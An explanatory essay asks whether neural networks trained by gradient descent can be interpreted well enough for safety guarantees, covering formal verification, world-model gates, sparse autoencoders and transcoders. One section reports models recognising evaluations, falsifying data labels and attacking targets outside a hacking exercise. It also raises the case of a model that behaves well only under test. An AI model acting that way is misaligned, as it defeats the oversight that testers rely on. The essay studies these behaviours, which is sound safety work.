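# Can AI systems trained by gradient descent be made interpretable enough for safety guarantees?

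## Gradient descent, interpretability and safety guarantees

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a sentence or an image into an output. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Engineers choose the network's layout, the training data and a measure of error, then run gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each adjustment from a small random batch of the data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind the resulting abilities.

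A safety guarantee is a proof or quantitative bound that limits how a system can misbehave, together with the assumptions behind it. Engineers derive guarantees for a bridge or an aircraft controller from its design. A trained network has weights in place of such a design, and they come without an explanation, which makes it hard to vouch for the network in advance. Interpretability is the extent to which people can work out what the network computes internally and what its internal states refer to.

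### One step of gradient descent

Every training run has four ingredients, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list as the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, an objective that measures performance on the data, and a learning rule. In its plainest form the rule is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

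where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $L$ for the error. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how steeply the error rises as each weight rises, and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

To illustrate a step, suppose a small network should convert yards to feet. It multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$, replaces the product with zero if it is negative (a common operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second weight $a$. The weights start at $w = 1$ and $a = 2$, and the only training example is that 1 yard is 3 feet. The output is 2, which is 1 too low, so the squared error is 1. Calculus gives slopes of −4 for $w$ and −2 for $a$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the rule raises $w$ by 0.2 and $a$ by 0.1. The output becomes 1.2 × 2.1 = 2.52, and the squared error falls to 0.23. After about a dozen more steps, the weights settle near $w = 1.366$ and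 $a = 2.197$. Their product is 3, so the network now converts any positive length correctly.

A person would have written $w = 1$ and $a = 3$, which is easier to read, but the error is zero for both pairs, so there is no slope leading from one to the other. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying everything that enters such a neuron by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Zhao (2025) explains in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of such changes, that swapping the neurons of a hidden layer also leaves the function unchanged. Ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, all with the same error. Where training ends depends partly on where it starts. If the yards network starts at $w = 2$ and $a = 1$,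 the two final values trade places.

This alone is a mild obstacle, since a reader can divide out a scale factor or renumber the neurons. It is worse when two quite different methods give the same answers. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People might do such sums with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. Any method that gets the sums right has the same error. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which favours solutions with smaller ones (in the yards network, two equal weights near 1.73), but nothing in the usual objective measures how easily a person could follow the result.

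Experimenters can record every weight, gradient and activation (an internal value that a network computes on the way to its output). Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty of interpreting networks to complexity rather than to a lack of access.

### What the text of a program supplies

Insertion sort, one of the simplest sorting programs, is a useful comparison because one can argue from its description alone that it works. It takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each where it belongs among those already placed. After the first step, the sorted part holds a single item, so it is in order. Each later step puts one new item in its proper place and leaves the rest in sequence, so the sorted part stays in order. When the items run out, the sorted part is the whole list. The argument covers lists of every length, including lists nobody will ever try. Programmers call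 a fact that stays true at every step, such as "the sorted part is in order", an invariant.

Even a readable program can be hard to prove correct. TimSort, a faster and more complicated sorting method from 2002, became the default in Python, Java and Android and ran on billions of devices. In 2013, de Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, set out with colleagues to prove it correct, but failed because it contained a bug. TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already sorted and stores their lengths in a small block of memory. Its design relied on each stretch being longer than the next two together. If that holds, the lengths grow so fast that a few stretches cover even a huge list, and the small block is big enough. But the program checked this condition only for the last three stretches, which did not guarantee that it held for earlier ones. The group built a list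 that overflowed the block and crashed the program. In Java the smallest such list has 67,108,864 items, which may be why a decade of use had not exposed the bug. They then changed the check to cover the last four stretches and proved the new version correct, in more than two million inference steps and thousands of manual ones.

So the text gave them a stated condition to test and a line of code to repair. Someone who trains a network to sort gets a table of weights instead. The network may well maintain something like an invariant, but people have to find it before they can reason from it.

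### Policy and world model

Sorting is a closed problem, but a system that acts in the world also has to cope with what its actions cause. For example, a cart carrying goods through a warehouse where people walk can drive on, turn or brake at each moment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the system's task and everything it has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible action. A world model, in the sense that matters for planning, predicts what follows an action, such as where the cart and a nearby person will be if the cart keeps its speed for a second.

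Engineers can build the two as separate parts, but they do not have to. Write $h$ for the history, $g$ for the task, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the next observation. The chain rule of probability then gives

$$p(o, a \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h, g) \; p(o \mid h, a, g)$$

with the policy as the first factor on the right and the world model as the second. A network that learns to predict whole sequences of actions and observations learns both. Zhu points out that this includes language models. Where the next item in the sequence is an action, the model's prediction serves as a policy, and where it is an observation, as a world model. The same weights produce both predictions, and no boundary need run between them. Zhu also warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting what an action will cause, particularly for unfamiliar actions or over long stretches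 of time.

Even a network trained only to act may contain a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned one. Their procedure offers the agent a series of either-or goals and notes which alternative it pursues. A competent agent tends to pursue the likelier one, so each choice carries information about the odds in the environment, and enough choices pin the odds down. Suppose the agent handles goals of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, and its success rate is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. Then the estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P$ satisfies

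$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a 50% probability, the error is at most 0.05 if the agent is optimal and $n = 201$. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and has fixed rules, and that the agent observes it fully and does not randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partial observation and to agents that randomise. The procedure recovers a less accurate model from agents that randomise.

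The result is less useful for safety than it sounds, because the procedure recovers the model from the agent's choices and does not locate it in the weights. The bound is also weak for rare events, and serious accidents are often rare. For a one-in-ten-thousand event, the same agent's estimate could be off by 0.001, which is ten times the probability. Richens and colleagues also note that agents need not learn some low-probability transitions at all.

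### Specification and verifier

A guarantee also needs a world model, but one that people can use to check the system from outside. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with quantitative guarantees, which combine a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability of a violation. They observe that without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, but harm depends on outcomes. A world model is explicit if it is written as code, equations or a causal graph with named parts.

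For the cart, the specification might be that it never touches a person while it is moving. Suppose the world model says that the cart's top speed is 2 metres per second, that full braking slows it by 2 metres per second each second, and that people walk at 1.5 metres per second at most. Suppose also that the policy brakes fully within a tenth of a second of anyone coming within 3 metres. The cart rolls at most 0.2 metres before the brakes act and 1 metre afterwards. It stops within 1.1 seconds, and a person walks at most 1.65 metres in that time. Together they cover at most 2.85 metres, which is less than 3, so the specification holds.

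This is a real proof, and it is easy to see what could invalidate it. A person running at 3 metres per second would close 3.3 metres in the same time, and the calculation would no longer hold. The proof also assumes that the policy brakes in every such case. Reading the code is enough to confirm this if the policy is one line acting on a distance reading, but confirming it is most of the problem if the policy is a large network acting on camera images.

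### Test results, probability bounds and proofs

Test results show how a system behaved on the inputs testers tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and they infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This inference is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of a clean record over that distance. An engineer who wants 95% confidence can claim only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. The inference also requires that future driving resembles the test driving. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would make the old record inapplicable. Testers can also miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within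 a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test could also behave well only during tests.

A probability bound is a number that the true chance of failure cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. It covers inputs that nobody tried, because it comes from reasoning about how the system works. If each of two sensors misses at most one obstacle in a thousand, and they fail independently, both miss at most one in a million. Because the independence assumption is stated, a critic can challenge it by pointing out that fog might blind both sensors at once. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

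A proof shows that the system never violates the specification within the world model. People don't have to check the proof themselves, because a small program called a proof checker can confirm each step. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker is a few hundred lines of code. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, level 1 is ad-hoc testing, level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 gives a proof short enough for people to read and check.

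However, a proof that a policy is safe in a world model gives only a probability that it is safe in reality. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 20,000 steps, this bound is 98% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and 14% if $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand. The value of $\varepsilon$ has to be justified separately because the proof does not establish it.

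### The two questions of interpretability

*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) distinguishes models that are transparent by design, such as small decision trees, from complex models that people try to explain after training. To understand either kind, a person has to find out which algorithm the model runs and what its internal states refer to.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard for success, under which a person understands a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. A verifier would need that kind of knowledge to establish that the cart's network always brakes.

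Knowing which algorithm a network runs does not establish what its numbers refer to. Someone who knows that the yards network multiplies by three knows everything it computes, but still cannot tell from the weights whether it converts yards to feet or counts the wheels on tricycles. Insertion sort likewise does not show whether its list holds prices or ages. This makes no difference for sorting, but it matters for the cart because the specification is about people, and a proof about some number inside the network protects people only if that number tracks them. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A researcher who found the responsible internal state and labelled it "fish" would have a label that fits most of the photographs but is wrong about what the state detects.

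Research methods divide in roughly the same way. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and ask what each component does, while in concept-based work they start with a concept, such as "person", and look for a component that corresponds to it. A guarantee based on the internal states of the cart's network would need both kinds of result, and those results would have to hold in untested situations.

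Can people, or AI systems working on their behalf, understand networks trained by gradient descent well enough to bound the networks' behavior or prove claims about it? If not, can an explicit world model provide the guarantee without anyone interpreting the network?

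## Deciding which part of a system must be understood

The objection to resting a safety guarantee on an uninterpreted network is a short argument:

1. Gradient descent selects weights for their performance on a sample of inputs.
2. Many different algorithms perform equally well on that sample.
3. Unless people know which algorithm the network learned, nothing follows about its behaviour on new inputs.
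4. A safety guarantee has to cover new inputs.

If all four premises hold, nobody can guarantee the safety of a system built on a trained network without first interpreting the network.

### The premises

Training selects for performance on samples, but the network's layout also influences the result. The yards network was trained on only one example, but any network with its layout that gets 1 yard right also gets every other positive length right.

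The same network shows how different algorithms can fit the same data. If the input is −1 yard, meaning a yard backwards, the ReLU replaces the negative product with zero, so the network outputs 0 feet. A program that multiplies by three would return −3. Both give the same output for every positive length, so testing only positive lengths cannot distinguish them.

The number of alternative rules grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations. If the training data cover 1,000 of them, $2^{1{,}047{,}576}$ yes-or-no rules agree with all the data. Most of these are arbitrary lookup tables that a training run would be very unlikely to reach. Networks tend to learn more regular rules, which is why they work on new data. But this tendency doesn't guarantee which rule a network learns, and a network with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches it to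 different behaviour) also fits every sample that lacks the trigger.

As with the self-driving car, a long clean test record limits a network's average error rate on new inputs, whatever algorithm it runs, as long as those inputs come from the same source as the tests. The limit does not cover an attacker who searches for inputs that fail. The premise that nothing follows about new inputs should therefore be narrowed to inputs that arise differently from the tests, when we have no further knowledge of the network. That knowledge need not be an interpretation. Anyone can calculate from the yards network's two weights that it returns between 0 and 6 for any input from 0 to 2, without knowing that it converts yards to feet.

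A guarantee must also cover new inputs, but it concerns what happens in the world, and a network's outputs matter only if they affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues base their main reply on this distinction. They propose that the policy may stay opaque if a trusted world model and a verifier bound its effects.

### An opaque policy behind a gate

In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes the arrangement as a gate. Any kind of AI system can propose an action. The verifier uses the world model to predict the results and compares them with the safety specification. The action goes ahead only if the chance of a violation is below a threshold people have chosen. In a self-driving car, for example, a network might turn camera images into steering commands, while a separate model based on Newtonian physics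 predicts where the car and nearby objects will be. If the predicted path breaks a limit on collisions or acceleration, the car slows down or pulls over.

The guarantee uses a world model that engineers build outside the network and can inspect. The network may also have learned its own world model, but nobody has to find it for the guarantee to work.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) built a gate of this general kind for PocketFlow, a small software framework through which a language model issues commands to other programs. They treat the language model as a procedure with no contents that may return any command of the permitted types. They then compare an abstract description of the framework, a set of rules that obeys the safety policy for every possible command, with a description of how the framework operates. The two start in matching states, and every step of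 the operating version has a matching step in the abstract one, so by induction a run of any length obeys the policy. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks the proof.

The proof covers every command, so it holds however developers trained the language model and however capable the model is. Moon and Varshney compare this with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails. They rank three kinds of guarantee. Empirical guarantees cover the inputs testers tried, distributional guarantees cover inputs from a stated distribution, and universal guarantees cover every possible action. They say interpretability provides only empirical guarantees.

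However, the proof assumes that every external effect passes through the framework. A flaw in the operating system could open another route, and Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Users also have to trust the safety policy and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The limits on what the policy can express are perhaps more serious. A rule about who may receive an email is easy to enforce, but a rule against misleading the recipient is not, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their claims.

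Ammann makes a similar point about older proposals to "box" an AI system by allowing it only to answer questions. Such a system could still persuade people to do things. To rule that out, a verifier would have to predict what people do after reading a message, which requires a world model that includes people.

### Levels of world model and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5, roughly by how much safety each would provide if someone could build it. The right-hand column adds what people would have to check.

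| Level | World model | What people would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None stated; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | No stated model is available to check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, by testing |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written, such as those in the scientific literature |
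| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning | The whole model, by experts in the field |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | The laws and the proof |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in all possible worlds | The specification and the proof |

A sound abstraction is a simplified description that never excludes anything the detailed laws allow. If the detailed laws allow a falling object to be between 2.1 and 2.3 metres away, a model that predicts between 2 and 3 metres is sound, while one that predicts exactly 2.2 metres is not.

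On their verifier scale, the steps between ad-hoc testing (level 1) and a sound bound on the probability of failure (level 9) include more systematic testing and estimates that approach the true probability as computation increases.

A system with no stated world model or no quantitative guarantee is at level 0 on that scale and does not qualify as guaranteed safe AI, but there is no single pass mark above level 0. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that higher levels give more confidence but may be harder to reach, and that the co-authors differ in their approaches. She described the aim as a world model that people can audit, which in practice points to level 3 or above. The original objection still applies to a black-box simulator at level 1, because the guarantee depends on a network that nobody has interpreted.

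Few auditable models exist for most of the situations where people want to use AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas and says that models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

### A tank that must not overflow

A water tank is simple enough to have a world model that anyone can audit. It holds 10 units. At each step a network proposes an inflow $u$, and users draw off an amount $d$, the demand. The level $x$ changes according to

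$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t - d_t, \qquad d_t \ge 0$$

The specification is that the level never exceeds 10. A filter between the network and the valve allows the proposed inflow only if $x + u \le 10$, and otherwise keeps the valve shut for that step. At a level of 7, for example, it allows an inflow of 3 and blocks an inflow of 5.

To prove this, suppose the level is at most 10 when a step begins. If the filter allows the inflow, $x + u$ is at most 10. If it blocks the inflow, $u$ is zero and $x$ is still at most 10. Demand can only lower the level, so the next step also begins at 10 or less. "The level is at most 10" is therefore an invariant, like "the sorted part is in order" in insertion sort. It holds whatever the network outputs, even if the network is enormous, badly trained or hostile.

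The filter blocks some safe inflows because it assumes there will be no demand. If the level is 9 and users are about to draw 3 units, an inflow of 4 would be safe, but the filter blocks it. The specification also omits the purpose of the tank, so a network that always outputs zero passes the filter every time, even though the tank runs dry.

People still have to understand the equation, the valve and the gauge that measures the level. If the gauge reads 7 when the true level is 9, the filter will allow 3 more units and the tank will overflow. A plumber can check a gauge made from a float on a stick, but if a network estimates the level from camera images, the guarantee depends on that network, even though it proposes no actions.

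### Replacing the equation with a learned predictor

Now suppose nobody knows the equation. Engineers train a second network to predict the next level from the current level and the inflow, and the filter allows an inflow if the predicted level is at most 9.5. A prediction counts as an error if the true level is more than half a unit above it. The predictor makes no errors in 10,000 independent tests.

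If its error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003, so with 95% confidence the error rate is at most about 3 in 10,000 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of no error is then at least

$$(1 - 0.0003)^{1000} \approx 0.74$$

The tests assure only a 74% chance of no error, though the tank may well avoid overflow more often than that, because an error need not cause one. The 74% figure assumes that the risk stays below 0.0003 at each step, whatever happened in earlier steps. If only the average risk is that low and errors can be related, the assured figure drops to 70%. Assuring 99% for 1,000 steps would take about 300,000 tests without an error, and for a million steps about 300 million. The proof with the known equation covers any number of steps and needs no tests of the network.

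A bigger problem than the number of tests is that the calculation applies only if the controller operates under conditions like the tested ones, and a new controller can change those conditions. Suppose the data come from years in which human operators matched the inflow to the demand. When users drew 4 units, the operators let in 4, and the level did not change. The predictor, which has no data on demand, learns that an inflow of 4 leaves the level unchanged. It would pass every test drawn from those records. Then the new network proposes an inflow of 4 units when the level is 9 and nobody is drawing water. The filter allows it because the predictor expects the level to stay at 9, but the level would rise to 13, which is more than the tank can hold.

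The predictor has learned a correlation, but the filter needs a prediction of what an intervention will cause. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, draws the same distinction for vehicles. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety case has to establish what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility gets worse. Zou adds that learned world models usually leave operating limits and causal dependencies unstated, so an assessor cannot look them up.

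A controller's search can also favour plans that the predictor gets wrong, even if nobody intended it to. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of learned world models, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the predictor is wrong about one inflow plan in 10,000, and the controller, trained to deliver as much water as possible, examines 1,000 plans at each step. If the mistakes are independent, there is about a 10% chance that the predictor is wrong about at least one of those plans. A plan whose effect the predictor underestimates looks like a way to add more water within the limit, so the search will tend to choose it. The error rate can therefore rise from 0.01% on randomly chosen plans to near 10% on the plans the controller selects.

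### A leak that the equation omits

A written equation can also be wrong. Suppose groundwater seeps into the tank at 0.1 units per step, and the engineers left this out of the equation because they did not know about it. The filter lets the tank fill to 10. Then nobody draws water for a step, the valve stays shut as it should, and the level reaches 10.1. The proof still passes, because the proof checker uses only the written equation and takes no measurements from the tank.

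With the leak included in the equation, the level rises by 0.1 at every step even when the valve is shut and there is no demand, so no rule about the inflow can permanently prevent an overflow. Any attempt to prove the specification therefore fails, and the engineers can learn from the failure that the tank needs an overflow drain.

A learned predictor trained on readings from the leaking tank might have done better, because it could have picked up the seepage without anyone knowing the cause. But people can more easily criticise what the equation leaves out. A plumber can look at its three terms and ask about groundwater, but would learn nothing from a table of weights. According to Wang and colleagues, a physics simulator can carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one carries assumptions about its data and how far they generalise.

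People can also compare the model with reality once the system is running. Ammann suggests switching to a more conservative backup when observations drift from its predictions. A surplus of 0.1 units at every step would soon be noticeable in the tank.

### Models that recognise tests

The tank's filter makes the network's dispositions irrelevant only because the specification is about water. Nobody has a comparable equation for whether a language model deceives its users or pursues a hidden objective, and most of the evidence about such properties comes from tests of the model itself.

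Testing a predictor that receives only a level and an inflow is fairly straightforward in one respect because the two numbers look the same in a test as in real use. A language model receives far more information, and details such as implausibly convenient files or mistakes in a simulated website may reveal that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the general point that two policies can look identical under evaluation and diverge in deployment if the interactions reveal which setting they are in. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, conclude that test performance cannot put an upper limit on a hidden property of this kind, since a model that hides it during testing produces the same test results as a model without it.

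The damage depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves with probability $q$ otherwise. If it recognises a fraction $r$ of the tests, its chance of a clean record in $n$ tests is

$$\bigl(1 - (1-r)\,q\bigr)^n$$

If a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as real and recognises half of 1,000 tests, it has a 0.7% chance of passing them all, so the tests will almost certainly expose it. If it recognises 99.9% of them, that chance rises to 99%, and a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. Partial recognition is therefore tolerable if testers know how common it is. They generally do not, because they can count only the cases in which the model's output mentions that it may be in a test, and it may recognise other tests without mentioning it.

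Even counting only what they write in their reasoning, models now often show awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo judged that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because of this awareness and because the test period was only three days.

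OpenAI tried to get round the problem by taking 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and having each model produce a new final turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its runs, against 2.8% for Sol, so some of the improvement might have come from Astra being better at recognising tests. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on similar tasks. However, either model may have recognised tests without saying so, and the comparison does not put an upper limit on how often either one misbehaves.

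Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which an internet connection appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes it correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell whether Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. If so, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it behaves in real settings.

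Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. This offers some reassurance that a model that recognises a test will not necessarily exploit it. But a guarantee would require a bound on the effect in untested situations, which more testing of the same kind cannot supply. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes behavioural results as conditional on the evaluation regime, and this condition is hard to satisfy for a model that can detect the regime.

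Seth and Sankarapu consider tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability, or to measure bias and robustness within specified limits. They want evidence from inside the model for claims that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent, but they concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide that evidence on its own.

### Three standards of "interpretable enough"

How much interpretability is enough depends on what the guarantee must establish about the network. One standard is that people can find some faults by examining the network's internals. A single confirmed fault disproves a claim of safety and may show developers what to repair. But a search that finds no faults is weak evidence of safety unless the searchers can estimate what share of faults they would have found.

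Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, detected 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about 100 false alarms for every deception it detected. An investigator could still use the probe, but a verifier could not derive a bound from it, because the detection rate comes from particular scenarios and may be lower for kinds of deception that the experimenters did not include.

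A more demanding standard is that people can replace part of the system with a readable equivalent. Suppose researchers study the tank's predictor and find that it adds the inflow to the level and subtracts a typical demand. They can write this as an equation, drop the typical demand because it is not guaranteed, and have the filter use the result instead of the network. The network is then no longer in the system, so nobody needs to prove anything about it. The new program still needs its own check, because even a readable program can contain a bug, as TimSort did.

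Replacement will work better for some abilities than others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm they had discovered, but not the image processing they use to recognise their mother. If networks are similar, it may be possible to replace the parts that do calculations long before the parts that process images.

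If the network has to stay, and the guarantee depends on its output being right, people need a bound on its error for all relevant inputs. Let $f$ be the network, $g$ a readable description of what it should compute, and $D$ the set of relevant inputs. The standard is met when someone proves that

$$|f(z) - g(z)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } z \in D$$

with $\varepsilon$ small enough for the purpose. For the tank's predictor, $g$ could be the level plus the inflow, and $D$ all levels from 0 to 10 combined with all inflows from 0 to 5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the filter allows only predictions up to 9.5, then $x + u$ is at most 10 whenever the filter allows an inflow, and the earlier proof applies again. An average error of 0.5 would not do, because the controller might steer towards the inputs where the error is largest.

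The tank's relevant inputs form a rectangle of numbers that is easy to write down. Guaranteeing that the warehouse cart brakes for people is harder, because it requires bounding the vision network's error on every camera image that could arise with a person within 3 metres, including people in costume, behind glass or carrying a mattress. Nobody has defined that set of images in terms of pixels, so even an excellent proof method would have no precise statement to prove.

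## Reading a trained network

A vision network like the cart's produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for each image, and one of them, or some combination, may track whether a person is near. Researchers can record all these numbers, but to understand them they have to divide the network into parts simple enough to describe one at a time. They have tried dividing the activations or the weights, and training networks whose parts are simpler from the start.

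Most of this work concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's, and MLP layers process each list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

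### Splitting activations into features

Each neuron contributes a single activation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a neuron a less useful part to study than it first appears. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations, and letting the directions overlap.

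A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover those directions. It converts the activations $x$ into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Feature $i$ reads the direction $e_i$ and writes the direction $d_i$, while $b_i$ and $c$ are constants. Gradient descent adjusts all of these to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, and a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features small. Researchers or another language model then label a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

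Suppose a network has only two neurons but represents dogs, cats and horses in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The SAE uses the same three directions to encode and decode activations, and its constants are zero. A text about a dog, at strength 2, gives the activations $(2, 0)$. Multiplying by the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and the SAE replaces the negative values with zero. This leaves only the dog, at strength 2, and the SAE rebuilds $(2, 0)$ exactly. A text about a dog and a cat, each at strength 2, gives $(1, \sqrt3)$. The SAE assigns the dog and the cat a strength of 1 each, so it identifies the right concepts but rebuilds the activations at half their size.

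Researchers can measure such errors by running the network on the rebuilt activations. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, when run with that layer's activations rebuilt from the features, predicted text about as well as it had after 10% of its training. GPT-4 was already a capable model at that point, so the features capture a good deal. But they cover only one of many layers, and they don't show what the part they fail to rebuild does.

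The features an SAE does capture are also hard to use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 reports that because an SAE works on one token at a time, a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these features concern syntax or exact wording, which have little to do with safety. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE. The researchers tried this on a small open model that had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest ordinary features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. However, when it had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with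 the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

Other tools skip the list of features and produce words directly. Anthropic's Jacobian lens calculates how small changes in an intermediate activation affect the model's output, on average over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to read out the concepts that the activation represents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 improves the lens, mostly by discarding groups of positions that add noise to the average. The new version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The earlier lens was therefore missing some of those steps, so a concept's absence from a readout is weak evidence that the model is not using it.

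### Tracing one output

Features describe what a network represents at one point, but a verifier would also need to know how the network uses that information. Like an SAE, a transcoder works through a small number of active features, but it learns to reproduce the activations leaving a layer from those entering it, so it can stand in for the layer. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a forum post, describes replacing the attention and MLP parts of every layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with transcoders. Attention needs separate transcoders because a head (one of the units in an attention layer) compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another to set how much information to copy. About 10 to 20 query or key features are active per token.

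To build an attribution graph, researchers run the network on one prompt, replace the MLP layers with transcoders, and fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. Features then affect one another only through multiplication and addition, so one feature's contribution to another is its activation times the weight that connects them. The graph shows active features as nodes and contributions as arrows. Researchers delete the weak arrows and add nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

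For example, a model might complete "The city of Lyon is in" with "France". Suppose a Lyon feature has an activation of 3 and connects to a France feature with weight 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. A feature for "a country comes next" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.2, so it contributes 0.4, and the transcoders' errors contribute 0.3. The France feature receives 2.2 in total, and the labelled features supply 86% of it.

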